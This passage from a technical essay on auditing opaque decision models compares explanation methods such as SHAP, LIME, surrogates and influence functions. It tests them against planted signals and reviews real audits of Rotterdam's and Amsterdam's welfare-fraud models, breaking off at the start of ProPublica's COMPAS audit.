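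A surrogate can agree with the model on every case in the data and still use different reasons. If every applicant with arrears also has a low income and nobody else does, a surrogate that tests income will agree perfectly with a model that tests arrears. Only a query about someone with arrears and a high income, or with a low income and no arrears, can distinguish them. A surrogate is therefore evidence of how the model usually behaves on similar data, and the auditor should test any reason it suggests for one applicant by querying the model itself.

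### Invented applicants

A query that separates the effect of income from that of arrears may describe an applicant who does not exist, and most of these methods invent such applicants. Suppose that 20% of applicants are under 25 and 10% have spent more than 20 years in their current job. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so about 2% of its invented cases would have both properties, although almost no real applicant could. KernelSHAP and changing one feature at a time can produce similar combinations.

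As with interventional Shapley values, the training data may contain nobody like these people, and a neural network in particular may give them odd scores. If a few impossible cases have extreme scores, they can dominate an attribution for an ordinary applicant. The auditor can exclude impossible combinations or change linked features together, for example by reducing both age and years in the job. But if both features change, the test no longer shows which one the model responded to. It seems best to report both results when they differ.

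### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME, KernelSHAP and the tree-based estimates all depend on random samples, so a second run can give a different explanation for the same decision. Suppose the true shares of two features are 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, about a quarter of runs will rank the two features in the wrong order. Four times as many queries would halve the standard errors and reduce the proportion of wrong rankings to about 8%. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, so the auditor should run the method with several seeds and report how much the shares vary.

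Explanations can also differ sharply between two similar applicants with the same outcome. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers this an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. This is a fair criticism of LIME and surrogates, but not of all post-hoc methods. A counterfactual that the auditor has confirmed with a query involves no approximation, and exact Shapley values can differ between similar applicants because the model actually treats them differently.

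### Which training cases shaped the output

Neural networks have no exact weights on training cases like a forest's, so auditors rely on estimates such as influence functions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate the change in the model's error on a case $z_{\text{test}}$ after removing training case $z$ as

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

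where $n$ is the number of training cases, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of the average training error. A training case has a large influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that matters for $z_{\text{test}}$ and the other cases offer little resistance.

The formula works well for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether they would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data, and three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training case. The model's weights would not have revealed this, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights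 than the one for being a child.

Neural networks violate the formula's assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a small image network, but the test was easy because the network had only 2,616 parameters and they retrained it from its finished state instead of from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that later tests on larger networks were much less encouraging.

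The MAGIC method keeps every random choice in training fixed and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it calculates how a tiny change in the weight of each training case would have affected the final output. In tests that removed a random 1% of the data and retrained the model, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions get worse when more of the data is removed.

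This is strong evidence that an auditor can trace a neural network's output to its training data, provided that the lender kept enough records to repeat the training exactly. Explaining one prediction takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the computation should be manageable for most loan models. A more serious obstacle is that the method requires the trained model to change smoothly when the training data changes slightly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom can often find a smooth variant of a procedure, but if the lender has already trained its model another way, the results would describe a model trained with the variant, not the one that made the decision.

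A regulator with many complaints about one model may not need a separate calculation for each. One backward pass can process a weighted combination of several predictions, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the influences for all the predictions from a limited number of passes. Its results are better than those of other methods that use the same number of passes.

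The effect of a single training case is harder to establish, because retraining with a different random seed often changes the output more than removing one case does. To measure such effects for a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and, for each seed, trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing one example, for 2,550 training runs in total. Sindlinger and colleagues add that removing cases one at a time can miss the effect of a group. If the data contain two nearly identical borrowers, removing either one may change the score very little, although removing both would change it.

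### What each kind of access allows

| Method | Full model and training records | Queries | Past outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matched pairs | Yes | Yes | Only pairs that happen to occur, which may differ in other ways |
| Counterfactual | Yes; for some models a solver can prove that no smaller change works | Can find and confirm one, but rarely prove it is the smallest | Only a similar past applicant with a different outcome |
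| LIME, KernelSHAP, fitted trees | Yes, though exact methods are better for forests | Yes, more easily with scores than with decisions | No |
| Global surrogate | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it cannot separate features that always occur together |
| Influence of training cases | Yes, if the auditor can repeat the training | No | No |

Past outputs alone support the weakest conclusions. If a log shows that a lender rejected one applicant and approved another whose recorded features were the same except for a higher income, income may explain the difference, but the lender may also have updated the model or changed the threshold between the two decisions. An auditor who can query a fixed version of the model can test the effect of income directly. The operator can still make explanations look innocent, so the auditor should also check that the queried model reproduces past decisions and, where possible,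 inspect the model itself.

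## Controlled tests of explanations across model families

An auditor who explains one refusal with several methods may get different answers, and nothing in the case file shows which is right. Researchers therefore also test the methods on data they generated themselves, where they know which features affect the outcome. If a model has learned the wrong rule, a faithful explanation of it will not match the true one, so a mismatch does not prove that the explanation method failed.

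### Irrelevant features with many values

Most random forest software reports how important each feature is to the forest as a whole. The usual measure relies on impurity, which is zero for a group of borrowers who all repaid and highest when half of them defaulted. Each test in a tree splits a group into two that are less mixed on average. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from the tests that use it, weighted by the number of cases and averaged over the trees.

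Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, trained forests on 120 cases whose outcomes were random, like coin tosses. One of the five features was a continuous number, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None could predict the outcome, so all should have had the same importance, but over 1,000 repetitions the forests' importance measure strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. The researchers then made the two-category feature relevant by giving the outcome a probability of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. The feature's measured importance hardly rose, and the measure still failed to pick it out.

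The main cause is that a tree tries every split and keeps the best one. There are $2^{k-1}-1$ ways to divide $k$ unordered categories into two groups, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for twenty. With so many splits to try, one will probably fit the training cases well by chance. Sampling the cases with replacement makes this worse, because duplicated cases exaggerate chance patterns.

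Permutation importance, another common measure, shuffles a feature's values and counts how many more mistakes the forest then makes. It averaged about zero for irrelevant features, but it varied so much for those with many categories that one of them could easily rank first in a single run. When the relevant feature had only a weak effect (45% against 55%), that feature ranked first in 19% of runs, close to the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. With the strong effect, it ranked first in 93%. A forest that chooses features with a significance test and samples without replacement raised these figures to 37% and 99%.

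The impurity measure was partly right about the forest, though, because the trees did rely on the irrelevant features, and this made their predictions worse. With the strong effect, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases, while using only the relevant feature would have misclassified 30%.

This bias could mislead an audit for discrimination. A lender's records usually have two values for sex and thousands for income, so an auditor who ranks features by impurity may underestimate how much the model relies on sex.

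### Checking importance on cases a tree has not used

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, found a formula that connects impurity importance to path contributions. For a single tree, the importance of feature $k$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_k(x_i)\,y_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases used to train the tree, $c_k(x_i)$ is the path contribution of feature $k$ for case $i$, and $y_i$ is that case's outcome. The contributions average to zero over these cases, so the formula measures how closely they vary with the outcomes.

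The formula goes wrong because it evaluates the contributions against the same outcomes that determined them. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses and the tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single case. Each path then leads to the right outcome, and the features get credit for all the variation in the training data, although none of them can predict a new toss.

Li and colleagues instead calculate the average over the out-of-bag cases, those a tree did not draw for its training sample. An irrelevant feature's contributions are unrelated to the outcomes of these cases, so its importance is close to zero. They also prove that under the original measure, the expected total importance of irrelevant features is at most proportional to $d\log(np)/m$, where $d$ is the maximum tree depth, $p$ the number of features and $m$ the smallest number of cases in a leaf. Deep trees with small leaves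 therefore carry the greatest risk of assigning importance to irrelevant features. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones.

In their simulation, 50 features had between 2 and 51 values each, and the outcome depended on five of the ten features with the fewest values, the hardest case for the impurity measure. They also tested a faster correction from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018). The table shows the probability that each measure ranked a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The results are for forests that sorted cases into two classes and could have a single case in a leaf.

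| Measure | Probability of ranking the relevant feature higher |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 |
| SHAP, averaged over cases | 0.55 |
| Correction by Nembrini and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Out-of-bag correction by Li and colleagues | 0.76 |

SHAP did little better than chance, although TreeSHAP's values are exact. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) gives an example using Titanic passenger data, in which SHAP attributes part of a forest's predictions to the passenger's ID number, which should not predict who survived. The paper treats this as a violation of the rule that a missing feature gets no credit, but the forest did split on the ID number, so giving it no credit would have been false. The fault lies in the forest, and an auditor who finds an ID number among the reasons for a refusal should report it and criticise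 the model.

The same paper removes the spurious credit by multiplying each SHAP value by the passenger's outcome and averaging over the out-of-bag cases. This improves a ranking based on many people, but it cannot correct the explanation for a new applicant whose outcome is unknown.

For a single applicant, an auditor can check how much the shares depend on a few training cases. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a tree's tests fixed and add a few hypothetical training cases with unknown outcomes. If a leaf has 100 borrowers, 80 of whom defaulted, five extra cases could move its score from 0.80 to anywhere between 0.76 and 0.81. If the leaf has only five borrowers, four of whom defaulted, five extra cases could move the same score to anywhere between 0.40 and 0.90. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf scores, so the researchers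 can calculate its lowest and highest values over all the ways to distribute the extra cases among the leaves. They also use these intervals to reduce the credit that uninformative features get. A wide interval means that slightly different training data could have produced a very different share, though it does not make the original share wrong for the model in use.

### A method with a proof that it finds the true rule

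Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, present a method called LocalLSSFind, which aims to find the conditions that affect one person's outcome. They assume that the expected outcome follows a sum of threshold rules:

$$\text{expected outcome}=b_0+b_1\,r_1(x)+b_2\,r_2(x)+\dots+b_J\,r_J(x)$$

Each condition of a rule requires one feature to lie above or below a threshold. The term $r_j(x)$ is 1 if person $x$ meets all the conditions of rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, so $b_j$ is the amount that the rule adds to the starting value $b_0$ when it applies. For example, the chance of default might start at 10% and rise by 40 percentage points for people with both low income and high debts, and by 20 points for people with large arrears. For an applicant with a low income, high debts and small arrears, the correct answer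 is the combination "low income and high debts", together with "small arrears", because a rule with a single condition counts whether or not the person meets it.

The method works as follows:

1. For every path in the forest, list the tests that reduced impurity by at least a set amount, along with the direction the path took.
2. Find combinations of conditions that occur often on random paths, which go left or right with equal probability at each test. Such a path takes the right direction at $k$ tests only once in $2^k$ times, so the method multiplies the frequency of a combination of $k$ conditions by $2^k$.
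3. Discard any combination that contains a smaller one already found.
4. Keep the combinations that also occur on the applicant's own path in nearly every tree.

Vuk and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the probability that this list is exactly right approaches one as the amount of training data grows. The proof needs several assumptions besides the threshold rules:

- the features are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1;
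- no feature appears in two rules, and the number of relevant features stays fixed;
- the trees become ever deeper, their splits are not too lopsided, and the number of features considered at each split is in proportion to the total;
- every tree uses all the training cases, unlike in an ordinary random forest.

Rescaling can make any continuous feature evenly distributed, but it doesn't remove the dependence between income and arrears. A lender's data may also contain several rules that involve income.

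The simulations used 20 features and 500 trees. The researchers measured how often the ten highest-ranked combinations included all the correct ones, and compared this rate with that of the version of TreeSHAP that scores interactions. The ranges below cover different noise levels.

| True rules | Training cases | LocalLSSFind | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule with two to four conditions | 1,000 | at least 99.9% | 0% to 15% |
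| Two rules with two conditions each | 1,000 | 99.6% to 99.9% | below 0.1% |
| Two rules with three conditions each | 1,000 | 39% to 91% | below 0.4% |
| Two rules with four conditions each | 1,000 | 7% to 26% | 0% |
| Two rules with four conditions each | 10,000 | 59% to 79% | 0% |

The method works very well for simple rules but needs much more data for complicated ones. Few training cases share a long path with the applicant, so the last step has little evidence. With 1,000 cases, skipping that step usually gave better results for two rules with four conditions.

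TreeSHAP measures how features combine in the forest's output, and a forest of fully grown trees also fits the noise in its training data, so TreeSHAP's poor results do not show that it described the forests incorrectly. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are used to answer different questions. They also point out that "interaction" has no fixed meaning without a specific model. If arrears triple a person's risk and a low income doubles it, the two interact when we measure risk as a probability, but their effects add up when we take its logarithm.

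The researchers also applied the method to a random forest that predicts the scores of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The forest gave a 23-year-old man with four prior offences and a 35-year-old woman with thirteen the same 84% probability of a high score. The method attributed the man's result to the combination of his youth and prior offences, and the woman's mainly to her prior offences. These explanations sound sensible, but they are weak evidence for the method because nobody knows the correct ones.

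### Credit from a rule that did not apply

Exact Shapley values can attribute part of a person's score to a feature that had no effect on it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves this for models that use different linear formulas in different regions of the input space, even when the features are independent.

Suppose a lender's model scores employees by salary and self-employed people by business profits, and half of all applicants are self-employed. One employee also has a small business, with profits that would raise a self-employed person's score by 0.20 compared with average profits. Changing this employee's profits would not change the score. But in half of the feature orders, the profits are revealed before the employment status, when the applicant still has a 50% chance of being self-employed, so learning the profits adds 0.10. In the other orders it adds nothing.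 The Shapley value of the profits, which is the average over all orders, is therefore 0.05.

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant both locally and globally, but they count a feature as globally relevant only if it determines which formula applies. The profits do not qualify, although they matter to every self-employed applicant. Shapley values still give zero to a feature that appears in no formula and determines no region. The 0.05 credited to the profits correctly describes the average effect of learning them, but it would be a misleading reason in a letter to the employee. An auditor can catch this by changing the profits and rerunning the model.

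### Random weights and planted signals in neural networks

A simple test of an explanation method for neural networks is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Heat maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backwards, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they looked convincing even though they depended little on the trained weights. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

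In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with planted signals, such as a blurred background, that the networks learned to rely on. The explanations were poor at revealing a signal that the user didn't already suspect, especially one as hard to see as a blur. Some methods also falsely indicated that a network relied on a signal. An auditor of an image model should therefore treat a heat map as a reason to run an experiment, such as inserting logos into images, which confirmed CLIP's reliance on text.

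### Disagreement between methods and between models

With real data, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers compare explanations with one another. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same model. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), the attributions differed substantially, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them.

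Some of this disagreement occurs because the methods measure different things. For the credit-card network, for example, the gradient and Integrated Gradients had opposite signs, and both were correct. An auditor can resolve such a conflict by deciding which measurement is relevant.

Thackshanaramana varied the model instead. He trained five models on each of 24 datasets: a random forest, boosted trees from three programs, and a logistic regression. He kept only the test cases for which all five gave the same yes or no, 68% on average, and used SHAP to rank the features for each model. He then compared the rankings from every pair of models on each case, making 93,510 comparisons. He measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

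The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The paper reports that 55.6% of pairs with one tree model and one linear model had a correlation below 0.5. If that figure applies to all 93,510 comparisons, these pairs account for about 63% of the correlations below 0.5, and about 22% of pairs of tree models were also below 0.5.

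A correlation below 0.5 can overstate the practical difference between two explanations. If both cover 20 features and rank the three important ones identically but the 17 negligible ones in random order, their correlation will average about 0.39. The top-ranked features are a better guide. At least one of the top three differed in 76.8% of comparisons, but all three differed in only 8.0%. In the paper's example of a defendant with a high COMPAS risk, prior convictions ranked first and age second for the boosted trees, and the order was reversed for the logistic regression.

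### Same decision, different scores

The models in these comparisons gave the same decision for a case, but their scores could be very different. With a threshold of 50%, default risks of 55% and 95% both lead to a refusal, but SHAP divides up a different amount for each. Explanations can also differ when the scores are identical. Suppose one model gives a score of 0.80 to everyone with arrears and another gives 0.80 to everyone with a low income. An applicant with both gets the same score from each model, but the first score depends only on arrears and the second only on income, so the explanations can differ and still be faithful to their own models.

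Thackshanaramana also used different versions of SHAP for the models being compared, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. KernelSHAP's sampling error was small, but the two methods can treat left-out features differently. If TreeSHAP ran in its path-dependent form, some of the gap may come from the order of the splits in the trees. The output scale could matter too, since SHAP values are often in log-odds for boosted trees and in probabilities for random forests.

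He tried to isolate the effect of the model family with a second experiment on 20 datasets. Explanations from two XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of exactly 1, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. He considers this his central result, but the control is weak. With XGBoost's default settings, the seed changes almost nothing, so he was probably comparing two identical models. Comparing different tree programs is a fairer control. Their average correlation in the main study was 0.676, and the correlation between a random forest and boosted trees was only about 0.60.

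A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and neural network | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the random starting weights, and admits that the result does not fully fit his account of model families. If a lender has lost its network's weights, retraining on the same data may therefore produce a model that makes the same decision for different reasons.

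### How general the theorem is

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap between model families is unavoidable when features interact in the true relationship. According to the theorem, among models that make the same decisions, the explanations of tree models agree more closely with each other than with those of linear models, however much data there is.

The two halves of the proof conflict. According to one half, two tree models that make the same decisions have the same Shapley values, because these values depend only on the model's outputs and the distribution of the features. That reasoning doesn't require the models to be trees, so it would also apply to a tree and a linear model. But according to the other half, a tree and a linear model must have different Shapley values.

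Suppose the right decision is to refuse every applicant who has both arrears and a low income. A tree can do this with two tests, and a linear model can by giving one point for each condition and refusing at two points. The two models make the same decision for every applicant, so the Shapley values of their decisions are identical, even though the features interact.

The theorem works better for scores. If the trees learn the true scores and a linear model cannot, the two kinds of model give different scores, so their breakdowns can differ too. But two tree models then agree only if both learn the true relationship, which is a much stronger condition than making the same decisions.

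The paper also wrongly claims that the gap disappears if features do not interact. If the risk of default jumps once debts pass £20,000 and then stays level, a tree can represent the jump and a linear model cannot, so their shares for debts can differ without any interaction. Correlation between features does not imply an interaction either, although the paper argues that nearly every real table with correlated features meets its condition.

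The paper extends the theorem to neural networks by applying it to any two families that can represent different sets of functions. But large networks and large tree ensembles can both approximate almost any relationship, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a lasting gap between them. The 48.8% in the table needs another explanation, such as limited data or how the training programs search for a good fit.

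### What the disagreement means for an auditor

The measurements still support the conclusion that a lender's choice of model partly determines which reasons its applicants hear. On a census dataset used to predict income, Thackshanaramana compared 200 cases for which XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. Sex was consistently among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. If an auditor examined only one of the models, their view of whether sex mattered would depend on which one they examined.

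If XGBoost made the decision, the auditor has to explain XGBoost. A different explanation from a logistic regression that the lender never used does not make the breakdown wrong. Whether an applicant can appeal because an equally accurate model would have approved the loan is a separate question.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations over several models that agree on a case, and sending the case for human review if the average is below 0.5. A fifth model agreed with the explanations of four others 89% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The score could help a lender choose a model, or a researcher judge whether a pattern is likely to extend beyond one model. For a decision already made, however, it could lead a lender to withhold a correct explanation because other models' explanations differed.

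Another response is to combine the explanations. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average the attributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network. Averaging gives less weight to features on which the three models disagree, but the result does not describe any one of them. The researchers also use a different attribution method for each model, so they cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or the method.

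### How far planted signals resemble real data

Signals planted for a test are usually easier to separate than the factors in a loan file. Li and colleagues, for example, also tested their correction on measurements from the fruit fly genome. They picked five real features at random, generated the outcomes from those, and shuffled the values of every other feature. The shuffling made each feature clearly relevant or irrelevant, but it also removed the correlations between the two groups, which are a major difficulty in credit data.

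Correlations between features can change the results considerably. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that permutation importance favours correlated features, partly because trees tend to select them and partly because of how the measure shuffles their values. Vuk and colleagues expect their method to perform worse as correlations increase.

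A bias that is severe in a simulation can be minor in practice. In the COMPAS data, the three two-valued features had much lower impurity importance than age and the number of prior offences. Vuk and colleagues suspected that this was due to the measure's bias towards features with many values, but a corrected measure gave much the same result, as did adding random noise to the two-valued features to give them more values.

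A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single clear failure disproves a general guarantee, while a pass applies only to conditions like those in the test. An auditor can make the conditions more realistic by keeping the lender's real application files, with all their correlations, and generating only the outcomes from a known rule. The auditor can then train a model on this data with the lender's software and check which explanation methods recover the rule.

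If a method fails even then, the reason may be that the model did not learn the rule. To test faithfulness alone, the auditor can write a small scoring model by hand instead of training one, like the loan tree or the credit-card network. The auditor can check any claim about what the model computes against its formula, so any error in the explanation must come from the method.

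## What audits of systems in use have found

What an auditor can conclude about a real system depends largely on what its operator hands over, which may be the model, some past scores or almost nothing. With a hand-written test model, by contrast, whoever wrote it knows the formula.

| System | Model | What the auditors had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, welfare investigations | Boosted trees with 315 inputs | The model, its code and the training inputs | The training labels |
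| Amsterdam's Smart Check, welfare applications | Explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs | Versions of the model, its code and error counts by group | Records of individual applicants |
| COMPAS, risk of reoffending | A company's formula based on a questionnaire | Past scores and criminal records | The formula and many of its inputs |
| Achmea, insurance fraud | 100 random forests | The model and its data | Labels for undetected fraud |

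None of these systems classifies images or uses clustering or anomaly scores to flag people. The evidence about such models in earlier sections came from researchers' experiments, such as those with chest X-rays and factory products.

### Running Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model to rank them by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some investigators made home visits. The model had 500 boosted trees with up to nine tests each.

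Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years on information requests and negotiations before the city released the model. The city refused to share the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of it instead, but the charts' source code contained the records themselves, without names or outcomes. The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, according to the WIRED article, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

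The journalists counted anyone whose score fell in the top tenth of the training data as flagged, and they tested each input in two ways. First they compared groups as they occur in the data, such as men and women. Then they ran what amounts to a matched-pair test on every person by making two copies of the dataset, one with everyone as a man and one with everyone as a woman, and running the model on both.

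| Comparison | Groups as they occur | Same people, only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' rate of being flagged, relative to the overall 10% | almost 1.7 | 1.09 (with one child) |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Rate for people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement, relative to those who had | almost 2 | more than 1.5 |

An audit based only on past scores would have produced only the middle column. That column overstates the effect of being a parent, because parents also differed in other ways that raised their scores, such as having been in a relationship. Other differences between the sexes partly offset the effect of being a woman, so the column understates it.

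Many inputs cannot change independently. For example, someone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules and changed the linked inputs together. Some of the people they invented were still unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

Changing several characteristics at once had much larger effects. When the journalists changed all the records to describe migrant mothers, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they changed them to describe single Dutch men.

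The WIRED article also converts scores into ranks, with the highest numbers closest to investigation. A typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th. Changing his gender to female added 4,542 places, two children added 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The final rank was 28,717, well inside the top tenth. These steps add up exactly to the total change, but their sizes depend on the order of the changes, as in the path method for trees. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and by 0.022 for people without, so the step for gender would have been a slightly different size if the children had been added first.

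The ranks are less certain than the scores because the journalists did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from an average and a standard deviation that the city supplied. Because of the ranking, whether a person was investigated also depended on other people's scores, which a breakdown of that person's score leaves out.

These tests would have worked equally well on a neural network, but the trees would have allowed a more complete test of single inputs. The journalists tried values such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the number of days at the current address. The whole model contains at most 4,500 thresholds, so they could have listed its response to every possible number of days.

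### Faults in the code, the data and the target

Some of the most serious faults in Rotterdam's model would not have shown up in a breakdown of anyone's score. Caseworkers could enter comments about a person, and the city's software converted any comment to 1 and an empty field to 0. A comment that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that they showed none. A Shapley value could correctly show that the comment field raised a score, but an auditor would have to know how the software prepared the inputs to realise that the comment's content made no difference.

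Age was by far the most important input in the city's own evaluation. Importance rankings can be biased, but age also had a strong effect in the copied datasets, where the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 depending on age alone. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have contained about 880. Telling a young recipient that their age raised their score would accurately describe the model, but data on 52 people are poor evidence that young recipients break the rules more often.

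The choice of target caused further problems. The label "fraud" covered both deliberate violations and honest mistakes, and it existed only for people the city had investigated. About half of those investigated had broken the rules, compared with 21% of a random sample. The city had picked some people at random, some because of anonymous tips and some because they belonged to a group under review, such as all men in one postcode area. If tips were right more often than random checks and mostly concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud, even if men and women broke the rules equally often.

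Since the city withheld the labels, the journalists could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. The city's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that figure refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would raise that share from 21% to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", though that seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right.

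Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city never ran the test for over-represented groups that was included in the code, though officials said they had run similar ones. The city changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. The Pulitzer Center also reports that, by then, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not learn whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. Because the city retrained the model every year, the journalists' figures apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

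### A readable model with unequal errors

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports examined it too. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their values:

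$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{15}g_i(x_i)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the score, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g_i$ is the curve for input $i$. Some models of this kind also include terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone with the curves can read off exactly how much each input contributed to an applicant's score. The city investigated applicants who scored above 0.56.

The curves do not show which groups of people have which values. If applicants without Dutch nationality have moved house more often, and the curve for addresses rises, their scores will tend to be higher even though nationality is not in the model. An auditor needs both the model and data on people's nationalities to find such a gap.

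The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned counts of correct and incorrect flags by group. The original model had these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
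| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last suggests the opposite. They conflict because investigators considered a larger share of applications from non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. The figures in the table imply a share of about 60%, compared with 47% for Dutch applicants. Those judgements could also be biased, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

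City officials chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. They reweighted the training cases and retrained the model. Applicants with a Western nationality now counted for more if they had needed investigating and for less if they had not, and the weights for other applicants changed in the opposite direction. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for, grew.

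The city then tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. In the earlier tests, men and non-Dutch applicants had been at a disadvantage.

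The journalists suspect that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so ordinary applicants' scores were probably too high. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may account for part of the change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men. A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women the same.

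The city stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. It went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision difficult for that reason.

The journalists had to trust the city's calculations, and the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test cases. But the counts were much better evidence than the city's published description. The *Researchworthiness* page for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register was last changed in September 2025. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff, although the pilot supported neither claim.

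### Inferring a formula from past scores

The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS without being able to query the model. Diakopoulos describes query access as the minimum for examining a model. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them by name and date of birth with public criminal records. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that 3.75% were wrong.

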